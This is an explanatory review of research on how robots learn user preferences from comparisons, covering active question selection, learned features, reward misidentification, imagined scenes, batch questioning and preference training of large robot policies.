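A robot can also learn its features before it interacts with the user. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used data from people browsing robot behaviours for ones they liked. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot that helped them find objects. They chose from 5,192 videos for its screen, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

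Participants could answer questions about three behaviours at a time, or browse up to a hundred and try out any that looked interesting. On average, they tried about 73 behaviours while browsing and answered 15 questions. Trying a behaviour took about 9 seconds, and answering a question took about 27. The method, CLEA, turns the browsing into features in three steps.

1. Divide the behaviours on each screen into those the person tried and those they ignored.
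2. Draw two behaviours from one group and one from the other.
3. Train a network that represents each behaviour as a list of numbers, so that the two from the same group end up closer together than either is to the third.

The numbers in the list become the features. The robot then only has to learn the weights from a new user's answers, so it could choose its questions with any of the usual rules for weighted-sum cost functions.

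Dennler and colleagues tested the features with 42 new people, who each ranked five behaviours at a time in ten rounds. They compared CLEA with features from untrained networks, large pretrained models and autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a behaviour and reconstruct it. They also combined CLEA with autoencoders. A version of CLEA aligned best with users' preferences in 13 of 15 comparisons across three types of signal and five list lengths.

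Alignment was modest in absolute terms, never exceeding 0.44 out of 1 when averaged over 100 pairwise comparisons. CLEA without an autoencoder won only one of the 15 comparisons, and the best combination depended on the type of signal. When a more flexible reward model predicted choices between head movements, features from an untrained network were as good as CLEA's. The robot also didn't choose its questions for how informative they would be, so the study doesn't show how well active questioning works with such features.

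The learned features have no names, so a robot that reports uncertainty about "feature 5" is unlikely to get a useful answer from a user. Dennler and colleagues suggest explaining a feature by showing similar behaviours that earlier users chose. Measured by CLEA's features, the behaviours that new users liked tended to be close to ones that earlier users had chosen.

### Selecting questions for a neural network

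A neural network can also represent the whole reward function. But estimating information gain requires sampling plausible reward functions, which is hard when each has thousands of parameters. Researchers usually train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but training that many networks is slow.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep track of only a few directions in which the parameters can change. Their method, PreferenceEKF, represents the full set of parameters as

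parameters = A·z + starting parameters

where z is a list of 200 numbers and A is a fixed table that translates them into changes to the whole network. A bell curve over 5,000 parameters would need a table of 25 million variances and covariances, but one over 200 numbers needs only 40,000.

1. Train the network on a small initial set of answers and record how its parameters change.
2. Find the 200 main directions of change, which give A.
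3. Start with a bell-curve belief over z.
4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a complete network, and ask the question with the highest information gain across these networks.
5. Update the belief using an extended Kalman filter, a method from navigation and signal processing. It approximates the choice model with a straight line near the current estimate and shifts the estimate according to how surprising the answer was. Then return to step 4.

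After each question, the filter needs only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods retrained on all the answers. Without initial answers, random directions can replace those from step 2, but z may need to be longer.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. With 60 questions per task, it predicted choices at least as well as four other ways of tracking a network's uncertainty. It was about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Of three rules for choosing questions, only information gain matched or beat random selection with all five methods.

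However, the better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. Robots trained on rewards from any of the active methods performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of robots trained on the true reward. The main advantage of PreferenceEKF is therefore that it can select questions for a neural network quickly.

In the main experiments, a program supplied the answers using the same choice model that the robot assumed. When the answers came from many human annotators instead, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators, which a single bell curve can't represent. Another possible reason is that the model assumes people judge short clips by adding up rewards, and they may not.

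### When the robot can't compute the features in advance

All of these methods assume that the robot can compute or look up the features of a behaviour before showing it. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk, can't do this if the features are effects on the wearer's body, such as energy use. The wearer has to try each setting before those features can be known.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) have the robot learn two models at once. The forward model predicts how a setting will affect this user, and the inverse model, a Gaussian process, infers how the user values those effects. For each question, the user tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

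Information gain scores a setting by its predicted effects, which may differ a lot from the real ones if the forward model is wrong. Park and Collins therefore propose boundary lookahead. The robot finds 32 settings that would make informative comparisons with the current one and whose effects it could predict better with more data. For each candidate question, it works out how each answer would change both models, then picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about those 32 settings.

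In a test on 30 simulated users with eight settings and eight effects, the robot needed an estimated 958 questions to predict preferences with 10% error when it chose them at random, 563 when it chose them by information gain, and 413 when it chose them by boundary lookahead. At two minutes per question, even 413 questions would take nearly 14 hours.

Much of that effort went into telling apart behaviours with similar rewards. The test included pairs whose rewards differed by as little as 2% of the full range, and the simulated user answered those wrongly 24% of the time. For pairs that differed by at least 8%, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions.

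Park and Collins also tried a weighted sum in place of the Gaussian process. Its error levelled off above 10%, while the Gaussian process kept improving. But the simulated users in this comparison had curved reward functions, drawn from the same kind of Gaussian process that the robot used to learn, so the weighted sum's error was bound to level off. The Gaussian process did about as well on three other kinds of simulated user, with errors of 6.4% to 7.7% after 1,000 questions.

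The choice of question mattered more as the number of effects grew. Information gain needed fewer questions than random selection when there were few effects, but more with the most effects tested. Park and Collins think it tended to select combinations of effects about which the robot knew almost nothing, where the possible reward functions disagreed only because the robot had so little evidence. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage throughout. Nobody has yet tried the method on people.

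They also found that leaving effects that mattered to the user off the robot's list sharply increased the error, while including irrelevant ones increased it only slightly. They conclude that designers should generally keep an effect that has a moderate chance of mattering, but shouldn't add every effect they can measure.

### Fitting the answers for the wrong reason

Extra features can do far more damage than they did in that simulation. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, with a program using the true reward to choose between behaviours. They then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards.

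| Task | Test choices predicted | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted nearly all the test choices, but the robots trained on them often failed. On average, these robots scored higher on the learned rewards than robots trained on the true reward did, so poor training didn't cause the failures.

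In most of the feeding robot's training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose one trajectory leaves the spoon 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, another 10, and a third at the mouth. The rule "closer is better" ranks them in the same order as "further back is better". If the spoon ends up 5 centimetres behind the mouth, that is slightly worse than stopping at the mouth under the first rule, but better under the second. The network learned something like the second rule, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head.

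A weighted sum could make the same mistake if one of its features were the spoon's position from front to back. A neural network can make more kinds of mistakes, and they are harder to spot. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues found that the network gave slightly higher rewards for high joint speeds, because these coincided with high rewards in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. It performed much better when they removed the inputs that didn't affect the true reward.

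Larger networks didn't reliably help. In one comparison, the larger of two networks matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the states the robot later visited. Wrong answers also made the robots' behaviour much worse, even when the learned reward still predicted test choices accurately.

Park and Collins probably found extra features less harmful because they generated each effect separately, so an irrelevant one had no built-in tendency to rise and fall with the reward, and because they tested predictions over the same range of effects as in training. The joint speeds, by contrast, were correlated with the reward during training, and the robot then moved far outside the range that the comparisons had covered. A designer deciding whether to include a doubtful feature should therefore also ask whether the questions will separate it from the features that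 matter. Merker and colleagues avoid some of this risk by having a language model remove irrelevant features first.

Leaving out a feature that matters can be just as bad. When the network had no information about the food in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had all the relevant features. In the scratching task, the network had all the necessary measurements but couldn't combine them. Adding a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch improved performance greatly.

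### Questions that separate the explanations

Tien and colleagues tested whether asking about the robot's latest behaviour would solve this problem. The idea was that a user who sees the spoon go behind someone's head will reject it, and the robot can learn from that. They trained the robot repeatedly, each time adding comparisons that involved ten of its newest trajectories. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still predicted choices well, but the robot still performed poorly. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it used every possible pair that included a new trajectory instead of selecting the most informative pairs.

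*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning (2024)* calls the problem reward confusion and compares it to an error that can occur in reinforcement learning even when the reward is known. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, so programs could learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

Users can also help by explaining their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every question, the answers fit a preference for red just as well as a preference for size. The user can show that size is the reason by adding "because it picks up the large box".

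Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the network so that the first part accounts for the user's choice and the remainder gives both trajectories about the same reward. A looser version lets the remainder's reward differ between the trajectories, as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the preference.

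Hwang and colleagues tested the method by swapping the colours after training. At best, it predicted preferences 1.5 times as accurately as the methods they compared it with.

Changing the scene can also distinguish between explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the user move objects while the robot's motion stays the same. Pushing a robot's arm aside changes many features at once, but if the user moves only a vase, the correction must be about the vase. They show that such edits can reveal preferences that corrections to the robot's motion can't.

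A robot that selects its own questions could, in principle, do this without needing a reason or an edit. If its belief includes some reward functions that favour red and others that favour size, they will rank a large blue box and a small red one differently, so asking about that pair would have high information gain. This works only if the robot can show such a pair and its belief hasn't already ruled out the correct explanation. PreferenceEKF makes it practical to maintain such a belief for a neural network, but Zhou and Biyik leave its use against faulty rewards to future work.

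## Whether the result carries over to new situations and larger robot systems

Someone who has spent ten minutes answering a delivery robot's questions will probably expect it to behave well in the next building too. Whether it does depends on how well the learned weights transfer to new scenes. A separate problem is how many answers and how much computing time it takes to change the robot's behaviour. A planner can use new weights immediately, but many recent robots instead rely on a large neural network trained on demonstrations, and changing its behaviour can take far more of both.

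### Weights that work in only one place

A planner can apply learned weights to a map the user has never seen, but the user's answers reveal their preferences only on the trade-offs that came up during training. On the site with three routes, a robot that learns w = 30 for a user whose true weight is w = 3 still takes the right route.

Suppose the robot then moves to a second site. The short route takes five minutes and passes through ten metres of pedestrian area, and a detour takes 20 minutes and avoids it. For this user, the short route has a cost of 5 + 3 = 8 and the detour has a cost of 20. The robot estimates the cost of the short route at 35, so it takes the detour, whose cost to the user is two and a half times that of the short route.

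A low path error in one scene is therefore no guarantee for another, as Wilde and colleagues found with their mobile robot.

### Questions about imagined scenes

The robot could have avoided this mistake by asking about the second site beforehand. Suppose it considers w = 3 and w = 30 equally likely, and the user follows the logistic model with β = 1. The best question on the first site, a choice between B and C, removes only about 0.15 bits of uncertainty, while a choice between the short route and the detour on the second site removes almost a full bit.

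CRED, the method developed by Tung and colleagues, searches for such scenes automatically.

1. Propose a scene. Depending on the task, the robot can vary the wind, the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of streets.
2. Plan the best trajectory in this scene for each of several very different sets of weights that the robot still considers possible. The highest information gain of any pair of these trajectories becomes the scene's score.
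3. Use the scores so far to choose the next scene. A Gaussian process predicts the scores of untried scenes, and the robot tries the one with the highest predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. After a fixed number of scenes, show the user the best pair found, and update the belief.

Each trajectory in a question is the best one for some plausible user, so the person answering rarely has to compare two pointless routes. The method then searches for scenes in which those plausible users would disagree.

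Tung and colleagues first tested CRED in three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food along streets from a real map. Each task had ten simulated users with different weights. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. The correlation reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the streets. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and ten for the table. A method that planned with the robot's current best guess, plus some random exploration, levelled off at around 0.6.

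CRED learned more slowly or less accurately without either the search over scenes or the trajectories planned for different candidate weights. Choosing scenes at random also usually worked less well, except in the street task, where random trajectories in random scenes were competitive. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so they covered more combinations of features, but people found them harder to interpret.

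The grid includes combinations of features that no single scene offers, so it tests transfer better than accuracy in one training scene does. But it still measures the weights, and the researchers didn't use the learned weights to plan in new scenes and measure how much worse the results were than the user's best trajectories. Their earlier 2025 paper did report transfer to new grid worlds and street maps.

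### Six questions per task

Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people on a university campus. Every participant used three methods, answering six questions with each method in the tabletop task and six in the street task. The table shows medians.

| Method | Accuracy, tabletop | Accuracy, streets | Workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
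| Random trajectories in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Current best guess plus exploration | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly more accurate than both alternatives in both tasks, except on the tabletop, where its advantage over random trajectories was not significant. That is a good result for six answers, especially since the street task had taken about 16 with simulated users.

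Participants taught the robot preferences they had been given rather than their own. The instructions told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads, and mentioned that driving on grass might use more energy. The researchers then compared the learned reward with weights of 5 for asphalt, 2 for grass and 1 for distance. Participants couldn't have worked out from the instructions that grass should count exactly twice as much as distance, so some of the apparent error in the street task may come from participants who reasonably gave grass a different weight.

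CRED also assumes that a user applies the same weights in every scene. Someone might accept a robot driving on grass in summer but not after heavy rain. Unless the features include the weather, no single weight for grass can fit both situations, even with imagined scenes.

The search also takes a lot of computation, which Tung and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot tries 20 scenes with ten sets of weights each, it has to solve 200 planning problems before it can ask one question. For the lander, solving each problem meant training a policy by reinforcement learning.

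### Ten questions at a time

Even without imagined scenes, users can spend more time waiting for questions than answering them. Bıyık and Sadigh reduce the wait by having the robot choose ten questions at once, so it updates its belief and searches for new questions only once every ten answers. But the tenth question can't take the previous nine answers into account.

The robot starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, scores them all and keeps the best 200. There are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten pairs from 200, far too many to check. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs is quick but tends to produce ten similar questions. A better shortcut, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten remain.

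The journal version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, adds a method based on determinantal point processes, a class of probability distributions that favour varied sets. For two questions with information gains g1 and g2, the simplest form of the score is

g1² · g2² · (1 − s²)

where s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two near-copies worth 0.5 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, score 0.006. If a less similar question (s = 0.2) worth only 0.35 bits replaces one of them, the score rises to 0.029. The robot builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that gives the whole batch the highest score.

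In tests with 100 simulated users per task, this method learned significantly faster than the other ways of choosing a batch in four of five tasks. It took about 3 seconds to choose each question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time. A user would therefore wait about half a minute before each batch of ten.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of batching, because the slower method had to construct new trajectories while the batch methods picked from a prepared pool. The researchers acknowledge this difference but argue that choosing questions one at a time from the same pool would still be slow, because the robot would have to draw new weights and score the pool again after every answer.

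It's less clear how many extra answers batching requires. Under Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee for volume removal, matching 90% of the best strategy's performance could take 2.3 times as many questions as that strategy if they are chosen one at a time, and 23 times as many if they are chosen in batches of ten. The real number should be much lower, since the proof assumes that nine of every ten questions in a batch remove no volume. In a simple simulated system, the robot learned more per answer when questions were chosen one at a time, but batches still did better than random questions.

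Several people can also answer a batch in parallel. This works well if they all want the same thing, such as a robot that doesn't drop crates. But if they disagree, for example about how close it may drive to the canteen, the robot could learn a compromise that suits none of them.

### From planners to trained policies

A policy determines a robot's next action from what the robot observes. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It has no short list of weights that researchers could set from a user's answers, so they have to train it further or steer its output.

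Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trace preference training for robots back to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. In that approach, people compare short segments of behaviour, a neural network learns a reward that explains their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward. Bıyık and Sadigh say that Christiano and colleagues explored choosing questions by how much the reward estimates varied, but that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions needed.

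The approach became important for training language models. But Torne and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning step that Christiano and colleagues used takes too many trials on a real robot. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) also describes the reliance on reward models and reinforcement learning as an obstacle to wider use in robotics. Much recent work therefore tries to learn a better policy from people's choices with fewer trials.

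### Learning from recorded clips

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids new trials by training only on recorded behaviour. The system first learns an "advantage" for each action, roughly how good a decision it was. People's choices between clips give information only about each clip's total advantage. If a five-step clip has a total of 5, each step might be worth 1, or the last step might be worth 5 and the others nothing.

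Many earlier methods nevertheless use these uncertain values for single steps to train the policy. PAWS uses the total for the clip. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded clips, but gives each one a weight of

exp(total advantage / λ)

so it copies good clips much more than bad ones. A smaller λ makes it concentrate on the very best.

The researchers tested PAWS on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, using a program to answer the questions. After 500 comparisons, the robot succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, compared with 63% to 67% when trained with the values for single steps and 57% when it imitated all the clips equally. After 50 comparisons, it succeeded in about 51% of attempts with PAWS and 46% with plain imitation.

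Ten people then compared clips for two of the tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. Each person answered 50 questions per task, and each policy learned from only one person's 50 answers. The better version of PAWS opened the door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best competing method. For the button, the figures were 57% and 55%, too close to show a real difference.

PAWS drew pairs of clips at random from a fixed set instead of selecting its questions actively. The researchers gave every participant a description of the task and measured whether the robot completed it, so the results don't show whether a policy matched the preferences of the person who trained it. The policies were small networks, and Taranovic and colleagues leave larger and noisier sets of human answers to future work.

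### Comparing one quality at a time

Torne and colleagues trained a large policy on a real robot arm. They argue that a single choice between two long trajectories can be hard to make and interpret. For example, one robot picks up toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses a spatula but drops the toast. It's easy to say which robot is more hygienic, even though it's difficult to say which is better overall.

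Their annotators therefore watch two complete trajectories and choose the better one for each quality, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The annotators named the qualities themselves for the toast task, but the researchers fixed the list in advance for setting a table and placing a cube in a bowl.

A vision-language model learns from these choices to score a trajectory on any named quality. The researchers add the scores to the written instruction for each recording and train the policy on the recordings and their scored instructions. The policy learns which movements go with a high score for speed or a low score for hygiene. When the robot is in use, a person can ask for the scores they want. The researchers can also record the new policy's attempts, collect more choices and repeat the process.

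The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 attempts at each task. The "one overall choice" method used many more pairs of trajectories so that the number of answers would be similar.

| Task | Separate qualities | One overall choice | Imitation, with successful attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
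| Placing a cube | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

With 20 attempts per task, the individual percentages are uncertain, but the average difference is large. The method needed between 239 and 325 pairs of videos per task. For the toast task, annotators gave almost 1,500 judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 labels. Each judgement took roughly half as long as an overall choice, because annotators could answer several questions after watching the same two videos.

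Torne and colleagues don't describe actively selecting pairs, and they treat research on which comparisons to ask for as complementary to their own. Their training aims mainly at doing the task well by common standards, but the finished policy can still accommodate individual preferences. The same policy could put the cube in whichever of three bowls a person requested.

The trained policy could also combine qualities that did not appear together in its training recordings. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The policy placed the nut on the right peg faster than the robot did in any of the recordings.

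The named qualities resemble features, and the requested scores play a similar role to weights. Someone still has to choose the scores, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation. A short session of active questions might be a good way to find the right scores for each user. This would combine a policy trained on many people's answers with a few questions about one person's taste, but the researchers didn't try it.

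### Steering a policy that already works

Another approach starts from a policy that can already do the task and changes only its style. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, have the robot make a batch of attempts and keep the preferred ones. They train the policy in two modes, one on the preferred attempts and the other on all successful attempts. The robot then exaggerates the difference between the modes:

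new probability of P ∝ p(P) × [p(P | preferred) / p(P)]^g

where p(P) is the probability of trajectory P in the general mode, and g sets the strength of the effect. If g is above 1, the robot goes beyond simply copying the preferred attempts. Repeating the process can produce behaviour that the original policy almost never showed.

On a real arm, the height at which the robot carried a cube rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres after three rounds of 50 attempts. In a separate test, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The robot still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most rounds. In simulation, stronger steering reduced the success rate by 20% to 30%.

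These are large changes for 150 attempts, but they don't show that the method can learn a personal preference. The researchers selected attempts by a fixed criterion, such as speed or height. A user might want the cube carried a little higher, but not if it takes twice as long, and the tests didn't include such trade-offs. PrefPI also collects new attempts from the latest policy rather than looking for informative comparisons.

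Other recent methods reduce different kinds of effort. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and guides the robot's movements with a separate preference model trained on human interventions. *CHOP* (2026) uses people's choices between alternative paths to adapt navigation policies. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses answers generated by a vision-language model instead of a person's, and its pairwise methods select pairs at random. A model can generate many more answers than a person would, but those answers aren't evidence of what a particular user likes.

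### When the layout changes

Large policies also have trouble carrying a preference over to new surroundings. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested this in simulation with written preferences, such as keeping away from an object or holding a mug by its handle. Without extra training, the best policy they tried completed nearly all the tasks that came with a preference about movement, but it mostly did them in its usual way and scored only 24% for satisfying the preference.

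The researchers then trained the policy on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour and tested it in familiar and new layouts.

| | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 85.0% | 37.5% |
| Preference satisfaction | 82.5% | 28.4% |

A failed task counts as zero satisfaction, so the second row reflects both failed tasks and poorly satisfied preferences. Dividing the second row by the first row gives the average satisfaction among completed tasks, which fell from 97% to 76%. The policy therefore satisfied the preference less well even when it completed the task, but most of the drop in the second row came from failed tasks.

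Li and colleagues also found that adding layouts to the training data helped more than adding demonstrations in the same layouts. This fits the reasoning behind CRED, although their policy learned from demonstrations instead of choices. A planner with learned weights avoids much of the problem, because it can find a path to the goal in a new layout without further training. The weights only have to determine which path the user would prefer.

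### From test sessions to everyday use

Tung, Torne, Rho and their colleagues all ran their methods on real robots, but none followed users who kept a robot after the experiment. Li and colleagues point out that their work includes neither a real robot nor a long-term study with users. Someone who lives with a robot could change their mind about it after a few weeks, or find that a detour they chose on a screen irritates them every morning.

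Time could be an obstacle for exoskeletons, since the simulations by Park and Collins suggest that learning fine distinctions would take many hours of walking. Driving style seems easier to learn, because people can judge short animations. Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each about a simulated car and told them to aim for safe and efficient driving. About 70 answers were enough for the car to drive sensibly in the one scenario they tested.

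However, two of the ten participants gave answers that made collisions acceptable. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other participant regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. A real car would need hard safety limits to override such answers.
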